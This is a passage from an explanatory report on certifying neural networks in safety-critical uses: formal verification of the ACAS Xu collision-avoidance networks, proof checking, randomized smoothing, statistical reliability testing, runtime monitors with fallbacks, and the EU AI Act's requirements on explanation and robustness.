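Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 combinations, refuted 36 and ran out of time on 5. Of the refutations, 35 involved a single property and were acceptable, since the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The team had specified a requirement that it didn't really want. The remaining refutation revealed a real fault. After a "weak left" advisory and with a large vertical separation, one network could recommend something other than continuing left or "clear of conflict", which contradicted the lookup table. There had already been signs of the discrepancy in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

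The team also tested local robustness at five arbitrary points of one network. At one point, Reluplex found an input within a δ of 0.05 that changed the advisory, but proved that none existed within 0.025. At another, it proved robustness for every δ tried, taking 6 seconds for 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1. Katz and colleagues concluded that engineers would have to set the acceptable δ separately for different points.

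These networks are now an easy test. In the 2026 competition, tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 queries, which covered the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Three tools (alpha-beta-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) settled every query, proving 139 and refuting 47. Reluplex had failed to settle five of these queries, and its 41 proofs of the first property had taken more than four and a half days of computing. For many of the queries, alpha-beta-CROWN's listed time is around two seconds, though it used a graphics processor.

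The competition also added two sets of 50 queries based on ACAS Xu. One set tested for monotonicity, meaning that an output never reverses direction as an input grows, and four tools refuted all 50 queries. This result would matter to a designer who had assumed that the networks were monotonic.

Other aviation companies have also supplied verification problems. Collins Aerospace contributed three networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component from its sensor readings. Their specifications cover robustness to disturbed readings, monotonicity, and rules of the form "if the readings lie in this range, the estimate must lie in that one". Seven tools settled all 62 queries, proving 45 and refuting 17.

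### Checking the proof without trusting the prover

A verifier is itself a large program and may have bugs. Anyone can easily check a reported violation by running the network on the offending input, but when the verifier reports that no violation exists, the assessor has no such input to test.

The competition's penalty list shows that the worry is practical. Across 3,373 queries in the main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 58 from nnenum and one from alpha-beta-CROWN. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Vibecheck had none and came second overall, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. An authority would find it hard to accept such a program based on how it was written.

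Rounding can also make a proof unsound. Exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower than the usual floating-point arithmetic, so Reluplex used floating point and checked the accumulated error. Katz and colleagues admitted that this doesn't guarantee soundness. At (0.35, 0.35) the toy network's score is exactly 0, so a rounding error in the last digit could turn the alert on or off. For the same reason, the competition's organisers say that counterexamples very close to a boundary may change status depending on the numerical details of how a computer runs the network.

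The remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that verifying the verifiers themselves is usually infeasible, and that with written proofs only the checker needs to be reliable. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this method for Marabou, a later verifier by Katz and others. Marabou's proofs use the Farkas lemma, the theorem that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them produces an obvious contradiction.

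The toy network shows how little an assessor would have to do. Suppose that somewhere in the square of size 0.2, with x1 ≤ x2, the network raises no alert. Then three inequalities must hold:

- 0.4 − x1 ≤ 0
- x1 − x2 ≤ 0
- x1 + x2 − 0.7 ≤ 0

Doubling the first inequality and adding the other two cancels both inputs and leaves 0.1 ≤ 0, which is impossible. The certificate for this case is the weights 2, 1 and 1. When x1 ≥ x2, the single inequality 2·x1 − 0.7 ≤ 0 replaces the last two, and the weights 2 and 1 lead to the same contradiction. The assessor also has to confirm that the two cases cover the whole square and that h2 is always on, but doesn't need to know how the verifier found the weights.

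For real networks these certificates get long, since they must account for every branch of the search. Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits for the first ACAS Xu property alone. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that writing proofs uses a lot of memory and forces verifiers to switch off some shortcuts. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method that shrinks proofs by 37% to 82% on average but adds 7% to 20% to verification time.

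According to *PICID* (2025), only a handful of verifiers produced proofs, and the one formally verified checker was practical only for small networks. Even a verified checker contains some code that the assessor takes on trust. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which deals with proofs from general logic solvers, describes a test in which a checker with two swapped exit commands still passed verification and then printed "verified" for every proof it rejected.

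The argument that an assessor needn't trust the maker is strongest for networks about the size of ACAS Xu. For larger networks, the assessor can rerun the query with a different verifier. This is a useful but weaker check, because many verifiers use the same bounding techniques and could share a mistake. The competition's rules don't yet require written proofs, though requiring them is a long-term goal.

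### Guarantees for a noisy copy

Randomized smoothing is another way to guarantee local robustness, and it doesn't require looking inside the network. The developer makes many copies of the input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each value in each copy, runs the network on the noisy copies and takes the most common answer. This procedure defines a new, smoothed classifier, and the guarantee applies to that classifier rather than the original network.

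Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within a straight-line distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

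The formula comes from bounding how much a shift in the input can reduce the winning class's lead. Moving the input by a distance r lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most the same amount. The two values can't meet until r reaches R, so the winning class stays ahead at any smaller distance. The argument doesn't depend on the network's size or design.

The smoothed classifier can disagree with the original. At (0.35, 0.35), the toy network raises no alert, but if the noise is small, about five-eighths of the noisy copies get a positive score, so the smoothed version raises one. A certificate for the smoothed classifier therefore does not cover a product that ships with the plain network.

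The developer also cannot know pA exactly, so they estimate it from samples and use a lower limit that holds with, say, 99.9% confidence. The proof therefore depends on a statistical bound, and about one certificate in a thousand could be wrong. The number of samples also limits the radius. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower limit on pA is about 0.993, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.23. With a hundred times as many samples, all still given the same label, the radius would be only about 1.91. More noise would also increase the radius, but it would blur the image that the network has to classify.

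A smoothed X-ray classifier can produce a certificate of local robustness with each answer, so its guarantees can extend to new patients' images, which proofs around a developer's test images don't cover. The hospital would have to run the network thousands of times per patient.

### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 asks for

A company that wants to offer this kind of evidence can follow ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023 for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The user states the domain, meaning the set of inputs over which the claim should hold, and chooses a property and a criterion for deciding whether the network meets it.

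The standard describes four types of property. Stability means that the output stays the same across the domain, as with the toy network's alert. Sensitivity concerns how far the output varies, as in a claim that the score stays between 0.1 and 0.9. Relevance concerns how much individual inputs influence the result. Reachability applies to networks that act repeatedly in an environment, and concerns which states the whole system can reach, such as two aircraft being too close together.

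The user then has to pick a method that suits the network's architecture and input type. The standard covers several, such as solvers and abstract interpretation, which includes interval bounds. It also spreads the work across design, validation, deployment and operation. This matters because engineers often alter a network after training it, for instance by rounding its weights to fit a smaller chip, and a proof about the original may not hold for the altered version.

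ISO/IEC 24029-2 doesn't set a general pass mark. A developer could follow it and prove stability only for disturbances too small to matter. An authority that accepts such proofs therefore has to agree with the applicant beforehand on the domain and the size of the disturbances.

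## The case for measured reliability and runtime monitors

A third view is that certification should rest mainly on how often a system makes mistakes in tests, together with limits that a separate component enforces during use. A hospital could have a readable explanation of every output of its X-ray classifier, plus a proof that small disturbances never change those outputs, without knowing how often the classifier misses pneumonia. To find out, someone has to run it on X-rays with known diagnoses and count the mistakes. People who hold this view needn't reject explanations or proofs, but they would certify a system that had neither if it did well enough in tests.

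### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and researchers still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such gaps in medical knowledge to argue against a general demand for explainable medical AI. *“Just” accuracy?*, which disagrees with London, quotes his central claim that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace in medicine. London concludes that careful testing matters most. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) quotes his warning that patients suffer when the demand for explanations takes priority over careful testing.

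Plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

On this view, the asthma rule in the pneumonia project shows instead that nobody should use a model to decide whom to send home until someone has tested it on that decision. But a trial would have exposed the problem by harming some of the asthmatics who took part, and the researchers found it safely by reading the rule.

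Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that explanation methods can help developers check a model as a whole, but that doctors should not use them to justify individual outputs. A doctor who sees a highlighted patch on an X-ray tends to assume that the model relied on the same feature the doctor sees there. The Error Statistics blog post *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) quotes their comparison with acetaminophen (paracetamol). Researchers disagree about how the drug works, but many randomised trials have shown that it is safe and effective. Ghassemi and colleagues want AI systems to be tested in the same way, across as many different populations as possible.

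A trial of this kind compares patients whose doctors had the system with patients whose doctors didn't, so its results reflect any harm from doctors trusting the system too much, as well as the classifier's error rate. Error Statistics quotes a similar proposal by Boris Babic and colleagues, who want regulators to look at how a device performs "in the hands of its intended users".

One reply to the drug analogy, from Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, is that aspirin's mechanism stays the same over time while many algorithms change as they receive new data. That difference disappears once a developer freezes the model, but their other example applies to frozen models too. Suppose an algorithm correctly learns that patients from a postcode near a toxic factory tend to have more serious cancers. If the factory closes, the algorithm will overestimate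 the danger for people who live there, and some will have surgery they don't need. These mistakes would be hard to notice, because a patient who recovers from an unnecessary operation looks like a success.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, think complex AI tools are more like radiography machines than drugs. Only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because it can fail in ways that the operator has to understand. They also doubt that trials are sufficient on their own. Trials are slow and expensive, their participants often differ from ordinary patients, and their results quickly become outdated. Developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before spending money on a trial. Cinà and colleagues see no need to choose between testing and explanation, since a hospital can ask for both.

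Other critics accept that a system may be reliable but question how doctors can use it. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls Ghassemi's position the Validation View and borrows a case from two other philosophers. An opaque system recommends that a patient with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why it ranks this treatment above the alternatives, which she needs to know to weigh the treatment against her own priorities. Holm allows that validation may be enough for decisions that patients and doctors don't make together. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, would permit black boxes only for patients in desperate circumstances, or where the physician can independently confirm the result.

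These objections concern how doctors should use a system more than whether an authority should certify it. An X-ray classifier that flags suspected pneumonia for a radiologist to confirm meets Chan's condition, but a system that ranks cancer treatments does not, however well it performs in tests.

### Reliability as a reason to believe

London's argument leaves open what should count as reliable. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, propose an answer called computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm produces trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow how. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They list four indicators of reliability:

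- verification and validation, which compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the model's core features or is an artefact of how someone built it
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- the judgement of experts

They also argue against relying on explanations. If a second program explains the first, the doctor needs a reason to trust the second, which may be just as opaque and may leave out variables that mattered. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a readable model such as Rudin's three-rule list, which needs no second program. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, add that people rely on human experts whose explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements.

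Durán and Jongsma don't think a reliable result settles what to do. Suppose an algorithm correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are putting safety first. Véliz and colleagues reply that facts and values are often harder to separate than this, because an algorithm that recommends chemotherapy may contain a judgement about pain and longevity that neither doctor nor patient can see.

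In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma stress that their list of indicators is open and unranked. That makes sense in a theory of when belief is justified, but a certifier needs a pass mark, and the theory doesn't determine whether a program with a good service history and weak validation passes. *From understanding to justifying* (2024), which applies the idea to forensic evidence, tolerates occasional errors as long as the algorithm is reliable overall, but certification requires someone to set a numerical limit on those errors.

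### How much testing a failure rate takes

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 2,995, this comes to just under 0.05. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials or more often would have less than a 5% chance of passing every trial, so a developer who sees no failures can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, this 95% bound is 3 divided by the number of failure-free trials.

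| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials, 95% confidence | Failure-free trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 460,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 1 in 1,000 times requires 2,995 trials if none fail, and about 4,740 if one does. The developer must fix the number of trials beforehand. A developer who keeps testing until the results look good, or who retrains the model after a failure and reuses the same test images, can't claim 95% confidence.

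The same arithmetic applies to hours of operation. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours, which Littlewood and Strigini (2014) trace to the requirement that no such failure be expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. Demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, of operation without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night with the same version of the software would need 340 years.

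Two pairs of researchers published this argument about software in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA used the classical statistics above. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as engineers fix faults, also need too much testing. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian methods, which start from a prior belief about the failure rate and update it.

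A Bayesian calculation shows that a failure-free record proves little about future reliability. If the assessor considers all failure rates equally likely at the start, then after T failure-free hours the probability of surviving another t hours is T / (T + t). After 10,000 failure-free hours, the chance of surviving another 10,000 is one half, and the chance of surviving another billion is about 1 in 100,000.

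Conventional avionics software doesn't meet the target by measurement either. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software assurance largely examines requirements, specifications and the like, while a failure rate concerns repeated executions. Authorities in effect accept DO-178C's traced requirements and coverage instead of a measured failure rate. Learned systems lack much of that evidence, and an applicant can't expect test counts to replace it at the highest assurance level.

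Developers can measure reliability when the required level is lower. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. A chest X-ray classifier is a plausible candidate for measurement, because a manufacturer could obtain a few thousand labelled images and an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the rate of missed pneumonia would be informative.

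The collision-avoidance developers' 1.5 million simulated encounters fall in between. Had there been no failures, they would have supported an upper bound of about 1 failure in 500,000 encounters, provided that real encounters resembled the simulated ones.

That proviso applies to every figure in the table. Error Statistics reports the econometrician Aris Spanos's complaint that this style of modelling assumes, without testing, that all data are independent draws from one unchanging source. For example, 3,000 X-rays from 300 patients are not 3,000 independent trials. A low overall failure rate can also hide a high rate in a subgroup. If only 30 of the 3,000 images came from portable machines, seeing no failures on those 30 rules out only failure rates above about 10%. The calculation also assumes that inputs are drawn at random, so it gives no protection against an attacker who chooses them.

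Developers can also spoil a test by choosing what goes into it. Error Statistics describes a Duke University model for choosing breast cancer patients' chemotherapy. Its developers had left out data points that didn't fit, and doctors were using it before anyone had validated it.

### A certificate in two stages

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) turn measured reliability into a procedure for regulators. They object that laws require high-risk AI to be acceptably safe without defining acceptable safety numerically.

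In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest tolerable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances the system must withstand, ε. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, because society accepts the accidents that still happen under it. They insist that engineers can't derive δ and that developers mustn't choose it. Setting ε requires both regulators and developers, because it depends on the conditions the system will face in use.

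In the second stage, the developer tests the system with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which Levy helped to create. RoMA takes one image that the network classifies correctly and makes many copies with random disturbances no larger than ε. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong label. It then checks whether these numbers follow a normal distribution, rescales them if they don't, and calculates the probability that a wrong label's confidence will cross a threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of images in a category, such as "pedestrian detected", and averages the results. It then adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. The system passes if the total is no higher than δ.

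This approach is attractive because an outside body can carry it out without seeing the model's weights and can repeat it after every update. If a retest against the same δ and ε gives a different result, the certificate is no longer valid. By contrast, a developer's account of its own quality process contains no claim that an assessor could refute.

Levy and Perl report a check of RoMA on the ACAS Xu networks, which are small enough for an exact count of failures. RoMA's estimates came within 1% of the exact figures in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

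Levy and Perl work through the example of an automatic emergency brake that uses a camera. They set δ at one failure in a billion operating hours and divide it among three hazards (glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise) based on how often the car will meet each one. The example only illustrates the steps, since they tested no braking system and report no failure rate.

Nor do they state how many images the brake would need, though the formula gives the answer. With n images and 99% confidence, Hoeffding's margin is

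√(ln 100 / 2n)

For 10,000 images this margin is 0.015, so the brake's bound couldn't fall below 1.5% even if no disturbed copy ever failed. Shrinking the margin to one in a billion takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, hundreds of millions of times more than simple counting would need. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, but at this target it makes the certificate unobtainable. The target is also a rate per hour, whereas the tools measure a rate per image, and a camera taking 30 frames a second produces 108,000 images an hour.

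A different weakness is that RoMA itself can produce very small probability estimates from few samples. Suppose the wrong label's confidence averages 0.2 over a thousand copies, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold is then six standard deviations above the average, and a normal curve gives a probability of about one in a billion. But hardly any of the thousand copies will lie more than three standard deviations out, so the sample is too small to test whether the curve still fits at six. RoMA was accurate to within 1% on ACAS Xu, but that doesn't support an estimate ten million times smaller than that 1%.

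gRoMA starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so it also does not count ordinary mistakes. A braking system that fails to detect one pedestrian in 50 on a clear day could still get a good score. A certifier would have to add a separate accuracy test.

Levy and Perl's certificate does not cover explainability, fairness, deliberate attacks or inputs outside ε. They warn that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the normality check often fails for language models when the disturbance is a typing error. Their most useful contribution is probably the first stage, which would work with any method of measurement.

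### Conformal prediction

A failure rate describes a system's performance over many cases, but a doctor treats one patient at a time. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi thinks doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives limited help with this by replacing a single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

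Suppose a hospital wants its X-ray classifier to list possible findings for each patient, and wants the list to include the correct finding for 90% of patients. The developer takes 999 labelled X-rays not used in training and records the classifier's confidence in the correct finding for each. If the 900th-highest value is 0.2, the software lists every finding with a confidence of at least 0.2 for each new patient. One patient's list might contain only pneumonia, while another's might contain both pneumonia and heart failure, which would be a reason to call a radiologist.

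The guarantee holds for any classifier, though a poor one produces longer lists. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 999, their value is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 900.

The 90% is an average over patients, though, so it could be 93% for nine-tenths of them and 63% for the rest. And the guarantee no longer holds when the population changes, as with the closed factory.

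### Monitors and fallbacks

Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, starts from the same gap between the reliability that tests can show and the reliability that avionics requires. He suggests that the software may not need to be that reliable if another part of the system can catch its failures.

The classic runtime-monitor design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex function that nobody fully trusts controls the system in normal operation, while a monitor checks whether the system's state meets a specified condition. If it doesn't, a switch gives control to a simple fallback that performs less well but can keep the system safe. The fallback is built and certified by conventional means. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, describes this kind of arrangement as run-time assurance. With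 such a design, the certifier can concentrate on the monitor, the switch and the fallback.

The monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed. For example, a drone that must not cross a boundary might have a top speed of 20 metres per second and a fallback that brakes at 4 metres per second squared. At top speed, it needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. If checking and switching take up to a second, the drone may cover another 20 metres before braking, so the monitor must act at least 70 metres from the boundary. This calculation doesn't depend on how the learned component chose the drone's path.

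Mathieu Damour and colleagues applied the idea to ACAS Xu in 2021. Their hybrid design divides the possible encounters into small boxes. Before use, engineers check for each box whether the network's advice agrees with the original lookup table. In flight, the system uses the network in the boxes that passed and the table in the others. It therefore stores only part of the table, which preserves some of the memory savings that made the networks attractive. The system would use the table in any box with a disagreement like the one Katz and colleagues found after a "weak left" advisory.

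The toy network could work the same way. Its developer has proved that it raises an alert whenever x1 is between 0.4 and 0.8 and x2 is between 0.2 and 0.6. A monitor can check whether a reading lies in that square with four comparisons, and use a hand-written rule if it doesn't. The monitor then restricts the network to inputs the proof covers, so the two kinds of evidence support each other.

### What a monitor adds to the numbers

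Suppose a model makes an error in 1 of every 1,000 cases and a monitor catches 99% of the errors. In a million cases, the model makes 1,000 errors and 10 get past the monitor, a rate of 1 in 100,000. This assumes that the fallback always works.

The monitor's 99% catch rate has to hold for the errors that this model actually makes. If fog confuses both the model and the monitor, the monitor will do worst where it is needed. If the monitor catches only 90% of the model's errors, 100 get through, a rate of 1 in 10,000, which is ten times what the designer expected. Butler and Finelli raised the same problem about software that uses several separately written versions. Its hoped-for reliability depends on the versions failing independently, which an assessor can't simply assume.

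Testing the monitor takes about as many cases as testing the whole system. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches 99% of errors, the developer needs a sample of 299 errors, and the monitor must catch them all. At one error per 1,000 cases, collecting that sample takes about 299,000 cases. Showing directly that the combined system fails less than once in 100,000 cases takes about 300,000. A monitor therefore reduces testing only if engineers can establish its catch rate another way, for instance by proving that simple code always detects a certain condition.

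False alarms matter as well. If the monitor interrupts 1% of correct outputs, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms in the same million cases, compared with 990 useful interventions. A radiologist who finds only one real error in every eleven referrals may stop looking carefully.

### Which conditions a monitor can check

A condition is monitorable if simple code can evaluate it from signals available at runtime, early enough for a safe fallback to take over. Distance to a boundary and the box an encounter falls in are both monitorable because they come from a few measurements.

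A monitor for the X-ray classifier can check whether the image is a chest X-ray from an approved type of machine, whether the patient is an adult, and whether the list of findings from conformal prediction contains more than one. It can't check whether the patient has pneumonia, since a simple program that could do that would make the classifier unnecessary. If a check flags a case, the case goes to a radiologist, which is safe as long as one is available. None of these checks will catch a confident mistake on an ordinary image.

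Levy and Perl propose a monitor that stops the car safely when conditions leave the certified range, as in extreme weather. The monitor may need a learned system to judge from a camera image whether the weather is too extreme, and that system would need its own evidence. A rain sensor would be easier to certify but would detect less.

The conditions that a runtime monitor can check for a language model mostly concern its actions. Simple code can block a payment above a fixed amount, because the amount is a number in a known field. It can't tell whether a summary of a patient's notes has left out an allergy that the notes mention only indirectly. A developer could use a second language model to check the summary, but if both models were trained on similar text, they may well miss the same allergy.

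## What the EU AI Act demands

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It requires companies to provide some explanation and some measurement of high-risk systems, but does not require a proof. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the resulting text.

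Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that already require outside checks under the EU laws listed in Annex I. Others are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III, which include hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, welfare and policing.

The chest X-ray classifier normally falls under Annex I because it is a medical device. The collision-avoidance network normally falls under Annex I too, but aviation has a separate route in which its own regulators write the rules. Providers of general-purpose language models also have separate duties, but if a company turns one of these models into a tool for ranking job applicants, that tool would normally fall under Annex III.

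The Act divides its requirements between the provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that buys an X-ray classifier is a deployer.

### Explaining outputs to deployers and to the people affected

Article 13 requires the provider to make a system transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals or banks, to interpret its outputs and use them appropriately. The provider does not owe this duty to the patients or borrowers affected. Most of the article concerns the instructions for use, which must give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could lower it. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain an output.

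Because of that qualifier, a provider whose system has no such ability apparently has nothing to describe. In 2023, Cecilia Panigutti and colleagues concluded that the draft Act neither required explainable-AI methods nor banned black boxes. The maker of an X-ray classifier could probably comply without saliency maps, by publishing error rates for different patients and machines and telling radiologists what the scores mean.

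Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a system during use. The provider must enable them, as far as is proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state

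The last two items concern control more than explanation. They resemble the switch and fallback of a Simplex design, with a person in place of the monitor. A designer of a runtime monitor would want to know what share of errors it catches, but Article 14 doesn't specify what share the person must catch.

Only Article 86 gives anything directly to the person affected by a decision. That person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of an Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that run critical infrastructure are exempt.

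Evaluating workers is an Annex III use, so a European teacher fired because of a score like IMPACT's could normally invoke Article 86. The article doesn't cover Annex I products, so it wouldn't help a patient whose pneumonia the X-ray classifier missed. Even the teacher may learn little, because the school could describe the main elements of its decision, such as low scores two years in a row, without explaining how the model produced those scores.

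### The Dun and Bradstreet ruling

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and data protection law sometimes does. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted that phrase in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025.

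A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun and Bradstreet had used an automated assessment to rate the customer as not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court held that the agency hadn't properly explained its logic. The Vienna authority responsible for enforcing that judgment declined to act. The customer appealed, and a Viennese court referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

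The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, since most people could not follow either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

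For the toy network, the formula m = h1 + h2 − 0.2 and a printout of every intermediate number would probably both fail the test. A statement that the alert would have stopped if x1 had been 0.3 might pass. But lowering both inputs to 0.35 would also have stopped the alert, and the ruling doesn't specify which change the company should report.

The word "actually" may turn out to be the most important part of the ruling. Vredenburgh and Rudin disagree about explaining an opaque model through a simpler imitation. An imitation that relies on different inputs doesn't describe the principles the company actually applied, so the ruling seems closer to Rudin on this point.

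The Court also ruled that a company can't refuse an explanation outright by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and may withhold a formula from the customer.

The GDPR right applies only to decisions made solely by automated means, while Article 86 also covers decisions that an official makes using a system's output. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be a solely automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The Court hasn't yet interpreted Article 86, but the article's wording is similar enough to the GDPR's that judges may well borrow from the Austrian case.

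### Accuracy and robustness without a number

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and the system must maintain it throughout its life. The provider's instructions must declare the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, both its own and those in its surroundings. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.

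A separate paragraph covers deliberate attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a mistake. Local robustness is therefore relevant to two requirements. A proof that no small disturbance changes the X-ray classifier's finding would be evidence for both, since it covers the inputs an attacker would pick. An estimate from random disturbances, such as RoMA's, would mostly help with the first.

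Article 15 doesn't require explanations or formal guarantees, and it sets no accuracy threshold. A provider whose classifier misses one in ten pneumonia cases must disclose that figure, but could still argue that this level of accuracy is appropriate for a tool that only moves urgent cases up a radiologist's list.

Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to setting a numerical requirement. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand to suit the system's purpose.

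A statistical bound would fit this duty well, but the provider chooses the failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that its classifier misses fewer than 1 in 100 pneumonias, a company needs to test it on 299 pneumonia cases without a miss. A company that chooses 1 in 20 needs only 59. Both have defined a threshold in advance, so an authority that prefers the first would have to argue that the second is inappropriate. In Levy and Perl's scheme, only a public authority can choose the failure rate. Article 9 does at least stop a company from choosing its threshold after testing.

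Articles 12 and 72 deal with the period after sale. Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events automatically, so that people can later identify risky situations and check how it has been working. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, and to check that it still complies. Through this monitoring, someone should notice a change like the closed factory.

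None of this amounts to a runtime monitor, because a log doesn't trigger a fallback. The classifier also can't log its own accuracy, because measuring that requires someone to supply the eventual diagnoses. The Commission had been due to impose a standard template for monitoring plans, but the European Parliament and Council replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

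### How a duty becomes testable

An inspector can't test a system against the word "appropriate", so EU product law usually relies on harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, a committee of experts drafts it, and national standards bodies comment and vote on the draft. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

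From then on, a provider that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Standards remain voluntary, but a provider that does not follow them must show for itself that its system's level of robustness is appropriate.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness among the areas in which it has requested standards. In the request, the Commission describes such standards as technology-neutral and performance-based. That suggests they will specify what a system should achieve and let the provider choose between, for example, a verifier and a large test set.

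Standards also help decide who does the checking.

| System | Who assesses it before sale or use |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring and credit scoring | The provider, with or without standards |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them; otherwise a notified body |
| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever the product law names |

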